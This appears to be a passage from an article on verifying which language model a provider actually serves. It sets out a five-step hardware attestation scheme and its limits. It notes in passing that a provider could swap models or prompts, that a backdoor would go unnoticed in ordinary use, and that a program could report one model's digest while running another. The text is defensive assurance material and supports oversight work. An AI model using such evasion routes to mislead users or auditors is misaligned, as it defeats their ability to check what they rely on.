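People who use a model on the developer's own servers never receive the weights, so they have nothing to verify. They can't run Microsoft's scanner either, because it needs the model's files.

The provider could publish a signed statement of which model it runs, but users would have to take its word for it. It could replace the model with a cheaper quantized version, change the system prompt or send some requests to a different model. Users might notice a change in the answers, but answers to the same prompt vary anyway, and a backdoor would not show up in ordinary use.

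Secure hardware could provide better evidence. Liu and Tsai describe a trusted execution environment as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. For a language model, this could work as follows:

1. The processor loads the serving program into a protected area that other software on the machine can't read or change, and computes the program's digest.
2. The program loads the weights and hashes them.
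3. The user's computer sends a new random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old statement.
4. The processor signs a statement with both digests, the random number and the public key for the user's connection. It uses a private key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
5. The user's computer checks the signature and compares the digests with the expected ones.

Including the connection's key in the statement stops the provider from presenting a statement from one machine and answering from another. If the program also hashes the system prompt, the statement can cover the prompt.

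This would make signed test results useful for served models. The provider could let an independent laboratory test the weights in private and sign the results together with the weights' digest. Users could then confirm that they were using the model the laboratory had tested, while the weights stayed secret. The program's digest is useful only if someone trustworthy has examined the program, since a program could be written to report the digest of one model and run another.

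Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that the provider, which has physical access to the machine, can't break the chip's protections. Large models run on many processors at once, so the protections have to cover every processor and the connections between them. A provider that changed its model every week would also need new tests every week, or users would see the digest of a model that no laboratory had tested.
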